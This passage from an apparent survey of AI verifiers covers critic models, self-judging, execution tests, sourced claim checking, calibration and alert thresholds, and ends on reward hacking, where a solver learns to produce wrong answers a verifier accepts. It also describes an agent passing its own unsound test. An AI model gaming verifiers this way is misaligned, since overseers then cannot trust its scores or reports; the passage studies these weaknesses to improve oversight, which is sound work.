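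Most of the training data came from a procedure the team called tampering. Contractors took Python code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also had to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. The team trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on the reward model.

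Inserting a known bug gave the raters something definite to look for. Without one, they might not notice that a critique had missed a serious problem, or be able to tell whether an obscure complaint was true. In automated tests, critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs.

When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, reviewers preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more inserted bugs than the contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. But it invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. The team could make CriticGPT's critiques longer by sampling 28 of them and adding a bonus for each passage criticised. Longer critiques included more real bugs but also more false ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT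 wrote fuller critiques than those working alone, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone.

To test the critic beyond code, the team ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly from non-code tasks, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

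The gap suggests that the critic found real faults outside code, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and the contractors could see its argument, which may have wrongly persuaded some of them. About three quarters of the flags did not lead to a substantially lower rating. The test also had no untrained critic, so it can't show how much of CriticGPT's performance came from training on code and how much came from abilities GPT-4 already had.

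McAleese and colleagues noted that their code samples were short and never spanned several files. Later verifiers have had to judge much longer work, including whole runs in which an AI agent edits files and executes commands. Training also increasingly mixes domains, as in the work of Su and colleagues.

### Models that judge their own solutions

*To Mix or To Merge*, from February 2026, compares how training in different domains affects judging. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train five versions of one 4-billion-parameter model, each to solve tasks in one domain. The agent version learned to complete multi-turn workplace tasks with software tools, and a program rewarded it when the simulated workplace ended in the right state.

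Each version then judged its own solutions to problems in mathematics (AIME 2024), code (LiveCodeBench), science (GPQA-Diamond) and instruction following (IFEval). For the scores below, it saw its reasoning without the final answer and judged whether that reasoning was enough to support a correct answer. Each verdict covers the whole trace, so the scores don't measure whether the judge can locate a faulty step.

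| Trained to solve | Mathematics | Code | Science | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91.8 | 95.7 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 93.8 | 93.7 | 56.2 | 64.2 | 77.0 |
| Code | 82.9 | 94.2 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 77.5 |
| Science | 86.2 | 97.1 | 78.5 | 71.0 | 83.2 |
| Instruction following | 90.4 | 91.6 | 72.3 | 61.6 | 79.0 |
| Agent tasks | 95.3 | 99.4 | 81.1 | 88.5 | 91.1 |

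The agent version was the best judge in every column. The researchers suggest that using tools taught it to check intermediate results, because it had to react to what each tool returned. This is plausible, but no experiment isolates the effect of the tools.

Training on either mathematics or code made the model better at solving problems in the other domain but worse at judging solutions there. Training on mathematics raised its solving accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 55.9% to 59.6% but made it 2 points worse at judging code. Training on code raised its solving accuracy on AIME from 56.0% to 61.6% but made it 9 points worse at judging mathematics.

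However, each model judged its own solutions, so each faced a different test. It would be fairer to have every version judge the same solutions. Self-grading also makes a lenient judge look better as its solutions improve. If the judge score is plain accuracy, a judge that accepted everything would score 56.0 on the starting model's AIME solutions and 77.7 on the mathematics version's. The mathematics version's score with only final answers visible rose from 72.9 to 81.2, and some of that rise may come from having more right answers to accept.

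The same arithmetic casts doubt on one of the researchers' explanations. They argue that judges do badly on instruction following because they accept responses whose reasoning contains a good plan, such as writing exactly three bullet points, even when the output doesn't follow it. But the version trained on all five domains followed the instructions correctly 93.5% of the time and scored only 27.5 as a judge. Wrong acceptances could make up at most 6.5% of its cases, so it must have rejected at least 70% of its correct responses. The prompt told the judge to answer "insufficient" when unsure, and the researchers counted a missing verdict as "insufficient", so either rule could have contributed to the low score.

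### What running a program adds

A verifier that only reads a program has to predict what it does, and it can be wrong about how the language behaves. In Python, for example, round(2.5) returns 2 because Python rounds halves to the nearest even number. A verifier that expects 3 will misjudge any program that depends on this, whereas running the line shows that the result is 2.

Tests still cover only some inputs. Suppose a function treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. It is wrong for 1700, 1800, 1900, 2100, 2200 and 2300, which are 6 of the 800 years from 1600 to 2399. If a bug affects a share q of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

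(1 − q)^n

Here q is 0.75%, so 100 random tests miss the bug 47% of the time. If the tests use only years from 1901 to 2099, they will never find it. A verifier that has learned the rule for century years could find it by reading one line.

Tests can also compare the wrong things. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output directly with the new query's. In the other run, the agent gave up on the original query twice, then ran it on a copy of the database with indexes added for speed. The output matched that of the new query on the unmodified database, but the new query failed the benchmark's hidden test.

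The query returned only the first 500 rows, and the two databases could order tied rows differently, so matching results did not prove that the queries were equivalent. The agent's own test had passed, but a language model that read the record of the run noticed the comparison was unsound.

Combining a verifier that reads code with tests that run it is most useful when the two miss different bugs. Suppose 60% of candidate programs are correct, and 98% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones pass the tests. A program that passes is then correct 88% of the time. If a verifier accepts 90% of the correct programs and 30% of the wrong ones, a program that passes both checks is correct 96% of the time. This assumes that the verifier and the tests make independent mistakes; if they miss the same bugs, the verifier adds little.

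Executable checks can also work outside programming. In *AutoPyVerifier* (2026), a language model writes candidate checking functions, and a search selects a small set that best predicts whether an output is correct. Across mathematics, code, function calling and instruction following, the search improved F1 by up to 55.0 points over the model's first set of checks. Giving the selected checks to a language model as a tool raised its accuracy by up to 17.0 points. The same method worked across these domains, but the most useful checks varied with the benchmark and the model.

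### One untrained verifier for both domains

Kwok and colleagues skip verifier training and prompt an existing language model to score two solutions from 1 to 20. Their method uses the probability the model assigns to each possible score. An ordinary judge outputs only the most likely score, which often produces ties. In a made-up example, a judge using a five-point scale gives solution A a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 4, and solution B a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45% chance of a 4. Taking only the most likely score gives both solutions a 5. Weighting each score by its probability gives 4.70 for A and 4.55 for B, so A ranks higher.

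The method also repeats the evaluation and uses several criteria. With C criteria, K repeats and G possible scores, the total score is

R = (1/CK) × Σ p(v) × φ(v)

where p(v) is the probability of score v in one evaluation, φ(v) is its numerical value, and the sum runs over all criteria, repeats and scores. For coding agents, the three criteria are whether the run meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs show signs of failure.

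In 100 evaluations of the database task, an ordinary five-point judge ranked the successful run above the failed one 12 times and tied them 88 times. Averaging over the five scores removed the ties and ranked the successful run higher 69 times, and a 20-point scale raised this to 77. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties by coin toss would have given about 56 correct rankings. But the ordinary judge never ranked the failed run higher, while the 20-point version did 23 times. An overseer might prefer a tie to a wrong ranking, because a tie can prompt a closer look.

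Kwok and colleagues tested each part of the method on pairs of correct and incorrect runs from Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Using the probabilities of 20 scores instead of one raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Increasing the number of evaluations from 1 to 16 raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Each criterion alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%.

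Repeating the evaluation has diminishing returns because it removes only random variation. If every evaluation shares an error b and has independent noise with variance σ², the average of K evaluations has a mean squared error of

b² + σ²/K

Increasing K shrinks the second term but not the first. A verifier that consistently overlooks a type of bug will still overlook it after 16 evaluations.

To choose among many solutions, the method starts by comparing each one with two others. Each solution appears first in one comparison and second in the other, because models can favour a position. The method then compares every solution with the few leading solutions. A formula converts the gap between two scores, which lie between 0 and 1, into a preference of at most 73%. These preferences are useful for ranking, but an overseer should not treat them as the probability that a solution is correct.

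The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved. All candidates on Terminal-Bench came from GPT-5.5, while those on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, came from three models. The verifier was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. Under "Perfect choice", a task counts as solved if at least one candidate was right.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Average attempt | Verifier's choice | Perfect choice |
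|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 |

The verifier captured 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench V2 has only 89 tasks, so the 3.4-point gain there is about three tasks.

Kwok and colleagues also compared the method with other judging methods on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, and on SWE-bench Lite, another set of software issues.

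| Method | SWE-bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 23.5 | 71.5 | 52.0 |
| Judge scores each solution separately | 29.7 | 83.3 | 63.5 |
| Earlier method of comparing pairs | 31.0 | 86.0 | 73.3 |
| Kwok and colleagues' method | 33.0 | 90.0 | 73.3 |

One untrained method helped in both mathematics and code, so it is a serious alternative to a trained shared verifier. Its larger gains in mathematics don't show that it judges mathematics better, because best-of-N gains also depend on the candidates. The paper tests it against trained process or outcome verifiers only in robotics, where it chose the better of two recorded attempts 87.4% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best trained model.

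The method needs the probabilities of the scores, which some companies do not provide, so Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis and passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash for scoring. On the Terminal-Bench pairs, this reached 80.1% accuracy, compared with 74.9% using GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

The result on SWE-bench Verified warrants particular caution. In February 2026, five months before Kwok and colleagues' paper, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a verifier may get no credit for choosing a correct one. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026). The faulty tests affect about 82 problems, while the verifier's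 lead over the best of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, was 1.4 points, or seven problems.

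## Checking factual claims that need outside evidence

A verifier can run a line of Python to find out what it returns, but to check a claim about the population of Texas it needs outside evidence, such as a census table. Training on proofs gives it little practice with such claims, because the text alone is enough to judge whether a proof step follows. Even FoVer's natural-language inference tests didn't require outside evidence, because they supplied the premise.

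### A valid argument from a false premise

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) discusses an answer to the question of whether California or Texas has more people. The answer, slightly shortened, is:

1. Texas has 39.53 million people.
2. California has 39.24 million people.
3. So Texas has more people than California.
4. The answer is Texas.

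Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. But Texas had about 29.5 million people when California had 39.2 million, so line 1 and the conclusion are both false.

| Verifier | What it checks | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether each line follows from the earlier ones | Accept |
| Answer checker with the reference "California" | Whether the final answer matches | Reject, without saying where the error is |
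| Claim verifier with sources | Whether each line is true | Reject lines 1, 3 and 4 |
| Shared verifier | Both truth and validity | Reject line 1; line 3 is valid but rests on it |

An argument can be invalid even when all its claims are true. For example, "California has 39.24 million people, so it has more people than Texas" makes two true claims, and a claim verifier would pass both. The conclusion does not follow, however, because the argument gives no figure for Texas.

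Nothing in the wording of line 1 shows that it is wrong. Without sources, a verifier can only compare the line with what it learned in training. That may be enough to check the population of a large state, but not last year's accident count on one road.

### Splitting, searching, judging and combining

To check a text against evidence, a verifier usually splits it into separate claims, retrieves sources for each, judges each claim and combines the verdicts. Suppose a report states that the new layout on Mill Road opened in March 2023 and that accidents fell by a third in its first year because drivers slowed down. The verifier would check the opening date, the fall in accidents and its cause separately.

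| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Mill Road layout opened in March 2023 | A council notice with that date | Supported |
| Accidents there fell by a third in the first year | A table showing 42 before and 28 after | Supported |
| Drivers there slowed down | No speed survey | Undecided |
| Slower driving caused the fall | Nothing relevant | Undecided |

A cautious rule for combining verdicts is to mark the whole text "refuted" if any claim is refuted, "undecided" if none is refuted but at least one is undecided, and "supported" otherwise. Here the result is "undecided", and an overseer can see from the table which two claims to look into.

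Splitting can lose part of the meaning. The last claim depends on the word "because", and if the splitter drops it, nobody checks the report's main conclusion. A claim can also lose its context. Jacovi and colleagues describe a step about "Brown" for which the search returned irrelevant passages because the step no longer identified him as the basketball player Jaylen Brown.

Retrieval can miss the evidence or find only part of it. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 steps that their retrieved Wikipedia passages did not support, and 21 were true, so an overseer who treated these unsupported steps as false would have been wrong about half of the time. In 13 of the 21, the passages were relevant but the reader needed further knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. In six others the passages were irrelevant, one case involved "Brown", and in the last the evidence covered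 only one of the step's two claims.

When judging a claim, a model can rely on the claim's wording instead of the evidence. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) tests this on FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence, by keeping each claim fixed and swapping its evidence. Classifiers that could use the claim's wording reached about 84% accuracy, but they tended to keep the original verdict after the swap.

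Checking a claim against a document can also require a calculation. In one example, the claim is that water boils at 100°C and the document gives the boiling point as 212°F (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026, *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*). MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter verifier, wrongly rejected the claim. A smaller verifier, which writes out its reasoning, correctly accepted it, but its explanation wrongly equated 100°C with 100°F before giving the right conversion.

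When the verifier combines verdicts on individual claims, errors from missed evidence add up, just as false alarms add up over many steps. Scoring a text by its share of supported claims avoids this, but then nine correct background facts can outweigh one false conclusion.

### Separate labels for facts and logic

Jacovi and colleagues built REVEAL, a benchmark that labels reasoning steps separately on each of the two standards. It contains 1,002 answers that three language models wrote to 704 questions, with 3,360 steps in all. Annotators first marked whether each step brings in outside knowledge, draws an inference or does both. They then compared factual steps with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs, which is called checking attribution. They judged inferences as if every stated fact were true, so line 3 of the Texas argument counts as correct.

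At least one step lacked full support in 77.3% of the answers, while only 18.5% contained a faulty inference. Many unsupported steps are true, so the first figure overstates how often the models that wrote the answers got facts wrong. Even so, these models seem to have had more trouble with facts than with logic.

The verifiers mostly had more trouble with logic. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each verdict so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

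| Verifier | Attribution, two verdicts | Attribution, three verdicts | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion, trained on inference data | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| PaLM 2-L, prompted | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM, 540 billion, prompted | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2, 20 billion, prompted | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 |

T5, which was trained to decide whether one text supports another, was the best verifier at attribution and the worst at logic, where calling every step correct would have scored about 44. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims does not generalise to complex inferences. T5 tended to answer "incorrect", so a different cut-off might have recovered some of the loss. All the verifiers did worse when they had to distinguish contradicted claims from claims that lacked evidence, and T5's score fell by 33 points.

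A shared verifier must also recognise which standard applies to a step. The prompted models scored between 27.3 and 64.1 at telling factual steps from inferences. These scores may understate their ability, because steps that do both presumably counted for a third of the average despite making up only 1% of the data. A model that separated the two main types perfectly but never recognised the mixed ones would then score 66.7, so PaLM 2-L, at 64.1, may have separated the main types almost perfectly.

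Combining the step verdicts worked better than asking for a single verdict on the whole answer. PaLM 2-L scored 76.4 with the combination and 61.9 without it, and the other three prompted models also improved. Only about 20% of the answers were fully correct, which favours a rule that rejects an answer for one bad step. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current verifiers.

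### Training a verifier to search

REVEAL's verifiers received their evidence. Newer ones learn to find it, usually through reinforcement learning with a search tool. The danger is that training will reward lucky guesses, since there are only a few possible verdicts. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, therefore reward the evidence too. Their model searches a collection of documents up to three times, then gives a verdict and lists the passages it relied on. The reward is

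2 × w × [verdict is right] + overlap + format

The bracket is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The overlap is the number of passages in both the model's list and the annotators' list, divided by the number in either. The weight w is 1 if the model found all of the annotators' passages, 0.5 if it found more than half, and 0 otherwise. The format term is 1 for well-formed output.

Suppose the annotators listed four passages, and the model lists three of them plus an irrelevant one. If its verdict is right, it earns 1 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.6 points out of 4. A lucky guess of "supported" with no evidence earns only the 1 point for format. If the right verdict is "not enough information", w is always 1, because there may be no passages to find.

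He et al. report improvements of up to 22% in verdict accuracy and up to 150% in the evidence score. They used GPT-4o to filter the data, keeping only the claims for which it gave exactly the right verdict and evidence (about 70%), so the results may not hold for claims that are hard to settle. They also found that larger models tended to avoid the verdict "not enough information", which an overseer most needs when there is little evidence.

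*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter verifier to search the open web. At each turn the verifier can search, open a page or stop with a verdict, and it has at most 30 calls. The verdicts are "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information". The search tool excludes fact-checking sites and anything published after the claim, so the verifier can't copy a published verdict. The search agent in *ToE* (2026), by contrast, may consult sites such as PolitiFact and Snopes, and it can choose to look for counter-evidence.

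OpenFC was first trained to imitate 4,361 records of successful searches. A 30-billion-parameter research model carried out these searches, and GPT-5.1, which was not shown the correct verdict, reviewed each step after the first. OpenFC was then trained with reinforcement learning on 7,483 claims that it did not yet judge correctly every time. A correct verdict earned 1 point, with up to 0.15 more for efficient searching and 0.05 for format.

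The team tested OpenFC on six datasets and used the training portions of three of them. The figures below are simple averages of its accuracy on those three datasets and on the other three.

| Verifier | Three familiar datasets | Three new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, before training | 58.8 | 42.4 |
| OpenFC after imitation | 66.6 | 48.9 |
| OpenFC after reinforcement learning | 84.1 | 56.7 |
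| GPT-5.4 without search | 58.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 with its own web search | 73.8 | 56.1 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the average across all six datasets, on which OpenFC scores 70.4% and GPT-5.4 with search scores 65.0%. Nearly all of that lead comes from the familiar datasets, and the two score about the same on the new ones. OpenFC gained 14 points over its starting model on the new datasets, which cover climate, health and recent general claims, so some skill transferred between kinds of claim.

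Transfer depended on how the model was trained. With plain reinforcement learning, accuracy rose by 5 to 12 points on the familiar datasets but fell from 62.5% to 52.5% on ClaimPlus, the set of recent claims. The full method also rewarded efficient searching and gave extra weight to claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence, and it reached 65.6% on ClaimPlus. Each version was trained only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

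Search can also lower accuracy. On health claims, GPT-5.4 was right 61.5% of the time without search and 55.9% with it. The cause is unclear, but the verifier and the annotators may have judged claims by different standards. In SciFact, a set of scientific claims, "no information" means that a fixed collection of research abstracts does not settle the claim, although the web might. Wang and colleagues left out claims with that label for this reason. In a dataset that keeps them, a verifier could lose marks for finding better evidence than the annotators had.

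### From claims to arithmetic

In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) describe a claim verifier with 1 billion parameters that reads a document and a claim, writes a short rationale and decides whether the document supports the claim. It was trained on 24,100 examples with rationales written by GPT-4o-mini. They also tested it on arithmetic.

For the arithmetic test, GPT-4o turned each GSM8K test problem into a document and two claims, one with the right number and one with a plausible wrong number. Another version, ThinknCheck-Science, was also trained on 614 scientific claims and 398 of these arithmetic claims. The first two columns average the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims. Guessing would score 50 in every column.

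| Verifier | General claims | Scientific claims | Arithmetic claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 77.4 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| ThinknCheck, trained without rationales | 57.5 | 21.7 | 49.4 |
| ThinknCheck | 78.1 | 64.7 | 52.2 |
| ThinknCheck-Science | 79.2 | 66.4 | 61.0 |

Two verifiers that did well on general claims were close to guessing on school arithmetic. A similar 1-billion-parameter verifier rejected the claim that Janet makes 18 dollars a day at the market, even though the document gave everything needed to work it out. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the training data explains this, because most verdicts in the nine datasets behind the general claims require only finding a matching passage. Even in the dataset with the most step-by-step checking, only about 0.9% of the examples need it.

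The extra training did not harm performance on general claims, so the two standards were compatible at this small scale. The gain in arithmetic is less certain because the 398 training claims came from the same collection of 2,634 as the test. Unless the test excluded them, a model that had only memorised them would score about 59%. Even then, the test could have included the other claim from the same problem as a training claim.

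*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with mathematics. It trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier on mathematics problems, first with 15,000 written checks and then with reinforcement learning on another 50,000 samples. The verifier checks a solution forwards from the premises and backwards from the answer, and can run Python during either check. Choosing among 128 solutions to MATH500 problems, it reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for the best other process verifier tested. Its training was in mathematics, but the team also tested it on programming problems and, with web search, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

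None of these projects trained one verifier on proofs, programs and sourced claims and compared it with a specialist for each. Their results therefore don't show how much adding factual claims to the training would worsen a verifier's checking of mathematics and code, or how much training on each kind of material would improve its checking of the others.

Prompting can combine these standards without training. *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) uses separate prompts to check the mathematics, logic and facts of the same solution. *VerifiAgent* (2025) has one model check that an answer is complete and consistent, then choose a suitable tool for a further check. In the Texas argument, a separate factual check could flag line 1 while the logic check correctly passed line 3.

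### The reported "universal verifier" at OpenAI

In 2025, press reports suggested that OpenAI already had a verifier for many domains. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which summarized The Information's reporting in *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, described a "universal verifier" that automatically rates a model's responses in reinforcement learning, even on subjective tasks such as creative writing. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also used it for the model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Other accounts of The Information's reporting described a language model that grades another model's answers by researching them in various sources, but said the technical details were unclear.

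OpenAI's later statements are more general. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 system card that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking and recognise their mistakes. That passage does not explain how the company decides which answers to reward, and OpenAI used nearly the same wording in the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Jerry Tworek, a research leader at the company, discussed verifiers and reward design in an interview on The MAD Podcast, *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025), but the published summary gives no method.

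The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* reports that OpenAI also said it had done very little to tailor the Olympiad model to the competition and that the model worked without tools such as code interpreters. This describes the model that solved the problems, so it doesn't show whether a verifier consulted sources during training. The press accounts give no error rates for the verifier in any domain. They are evidence that OpenAI was pursuing a general verifier, but not that one verifier can reliably check mathematics, code and factual claims.

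## Testing a shared verifier and choosing between one and several

A single overall error rate would not be enough to judge OpenAI's verifier, even if OpenAI published one. A verifier can do well on average and still miss most errors in one domain, or do well only in the domains it was trained on. Anyone who plans to rely on a shared verifier has to test it separately in each domain, starting with one that was not in its training data.

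### Leaving out a whole domain

The test for transfer is to leave one domain out of training, measure the verifier on it, and repeat this for each domain. A random split of the data doesn't test transfer, because the verifier trains on every domain it is tested on, as VersaPRM did. If code is the domain left out, the programming questions in a general exam set must also be removed from the training data.

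The verifier's score on the domain left out of training should be compared with the score of the same base model without verifier training, to show whether the training helped, and with that of a specialist in the domain, to show how much there was to gain. By that measure, training on mathematics gave Su and colleagues' judge about half of the available gain on code but made it worse on safety. The base model should first get a few examples of the verdict format, because otherwise learning to give a usable verdict will look like transfer. This may have happened with ThinkPRM.

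The tester should also compare the trained verifier with a current frontier model prompted to do the same job. Large general models beat the small Lean-trained verifier on most of its tests, and Kwok and colleagues' scoring method needed no training. A trained verifier that loses this comparison may still be useful if it costs much less to run, or if the frontier model wrote the reasoning and might miss its own mistakes.

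Each domain needs two figures: the share of correct items that the verifier flags as wrong and the share of errors that it misses. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in verifiers used as training rewards. In one study, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers to MATH-500 problems and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

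Even within one domain, an average can hide large differences in a verifier's accuracy. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong responses it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the responses became stronger. Testers should therefore use responses from the model that the verifier will oversee, and they have to repeat the test when that model changes.

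### How often an alert is right

Suppose a verifier catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 5% of correct items in every domain. The table shows the results for 1,000 items in each of three domains that differ only in how many items are wrong.

| Share of items that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Alerts that are right | Errors among the items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 320 of 400 | 30 of 600 | 91% | 12% |
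| 10% | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 64% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 25% | 0.4% |

If π is the share of items that are wrong, r the share of errors caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are right = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

In the last domain, correct items outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alerts than correct ones. Error rates do differ this much in practice. Half of FoVer's training steps were wrong, compared with 0.2% of the steps in CRV's Boolean problems. If 0.2% of steps were wrong, only 3% of this verifier's alerts would be correct.

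Alerts can be useful even if only a quarter of them are right. The overseer reads 65 flagged items and finds 16 of the 20 errors, whereas 65 items picked at random would contain one or two. But a benchmark in which half of the items are wrong doesn't show that most alerts will be false in use.

### Setting a threshold for each domain

Raising the score that triggers an alert reduces false alarms, but the verifier then catches fewer errors. Suppose the overseer wants a share p of alerts to be right. Rearranging the formula gives the highest false-alarm rate that allows this:

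f = r × π/(1 − π) × (1 − p)/p

For a verifier to catch 80% of errors and be right in 80% of its flags, it can wrongly flag at most 13% of correct items when 40% of all items are wrong, 2.2% when 10% are, and 0.4% when 2% are. A threshold strict enough for the domain with 2% errors would miss errors needlessly in the domain with 40%.

Low false-alarm rates are also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.4%, a tester needs about 750 correct items with no false alarms. The catch rate is hard to measure when errors are rare. If 2% of items are wrong, a random sample of 1,250 contains about 25 errors. A catch rate of 80% estimated from that sample has a standard error of 8 points.

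How many false alarms an overseer should accept depends on the effort of checking an item and the harm from missing an error. If these are c and L, measured in the same units, an alert is worth raising when the probability of an error exceeds c/L. If a check takes ten minutes and a missed error takes ten hours to repair, the threshold is 1 in 60, so the overseer should tolerate a large majority of alerts being false.

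This rule works only if the verifier's score gives the probability of an error in the domain at hand. Suppose 40% of the items in training were wrong, and the verifier puts the probability of an error in some new item at 50%. In a domain where only 10% of items are wrong, the right figure would be 14%, and at 2% it would be 3%. The correction is

new odds = old odds × [π_new/(1 − π_new)] / [π_old/(1 − π_old)]

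The verifier's uncorrected score would have to be 86% in the second domain and 97% in the third to correspond to a true probability of 50%. The formula assumes that the domains differ only in their share of errors. But errors in a legal argument may also be harder to recognise than errors in arithmetic, so it is safer to set each domain's threshold using a labelled sample from that domain.

The default threshold of 0.5 can be a poor choice even within one domain. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, the discriminative process and outcome verifiers had nearly the same AUROC on familiar data, but at that threshold the process verifier caught 15.8% of the faulty translations and the outcome verifier caught 58.5%.

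### Whether scores work as probabilities

Scores are calibrated if about 70% of the items with a score of 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, describe two common measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups items into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share that is correct:

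ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |average score in bin b − share correct in bin b|

Here n_b of the n items fall in bin b. Pooling domains can make ECE uninformative. Suppose half of the items are mathematics, of which 50% are correct, and half are code, of which 90% are correct. A verifier that gives every item 0.7 has a pooled ECE of 0, although its ECE within each domain is 0.2 and it can't rank any items. Its Brier score is 0.21, compared with 0.17 for a verifier that gives 0.5 in mathematics and 0.9 in code.

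Park and colleagues compared the scores of published process verifiers with how often a solver went on to reach the right answer from the same step. The scores were often too high, especially for weaker solvers and for competition problems harder than the verifiers' training data. This need not harm best-of-N, which uses only the ranking, but it does harm decisions that use the score itself, such as how many solutions to sample. If each solution is right with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one right solution is

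n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

For a 95% chance of at least one success, this gives 5 samples when p is 50% and 29 when p is 10%. If the verifier estimates p at 50% but it is really 10%, five samples give only a 41% chance. Park and colleagues retrained the verifier's output layer to predict a range of probabilities, so that a user can plan with a value from the low end.

Other projects put calibration into the reward that trains the verifier. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), the verifier gives each response a rating v from 0 to 10, and the method converts this to a probability of 0.1 + 0.08v that the response is right. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, so the verifier gets the highest average reward by reporting its honest estimate. But the probability can't exceed 0.9, so a response that is 92% likely to be right gets the same top rating as one that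 is 99.9% likely. In a domain where 2% of items are wrong, most items could share that rating.

*SEVA* (2026) describes a verifier that checks whether sources support a claim. Its calibration term adds 0.15γ for a right verdict and subtracts 0.10γ for a wrong one, where γ is the verifier's stated confidence. If a verdict is right with probability a, the term averages γ × (0.25a − 0.10). This average is highest at full confidence whenever a is above 40%, so the term rewards full confidence even in verdicts that are right only half the time. The paper also attributes a remaining bias towards negative verdicts to this term.

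### When the verifier becomes the reward

Calibration matters more when the verifier's scores are used to train another model. *SWE-RM* (2025) compares two verifiers that were about equally good at picking a coding agent's best attempt. One was three times better calibrated, while the other often gave low scores to successful attempts and high scores to failed ones. According to the paper, such scores can make training unstable.

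The larger change is that the items no longer stay fixed, because the solver learns to produce whatever earns a high score. If the verifier that catches 80% of errors with 5% false alarms is used to give a reward of 1 or 0, right solutions earn 0.95 on average and wrong ones 0.20. If its mistakes are random, the solver still learns in the right direction, but the signal is only 75% as strong. Gupta and Joshi found that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

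But suppose the wrong solutions that the verifier accepts all share a feature that the solver can reliably produce. A wrong solution with that feature gets a reward of 1, slightly more than the average for a correct solution, so training makes such solutions more common. This is called reward hacking, though it doesn't require any intent from the solver.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured it in a setting where a computer can calculate the true score. Their test cases are small programs that allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the requester's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can work out exactly which features each decision depends on. A 4-billion-parameter model explained the decisions, and an explanation's true score was high if it named the features that mattered and few others.

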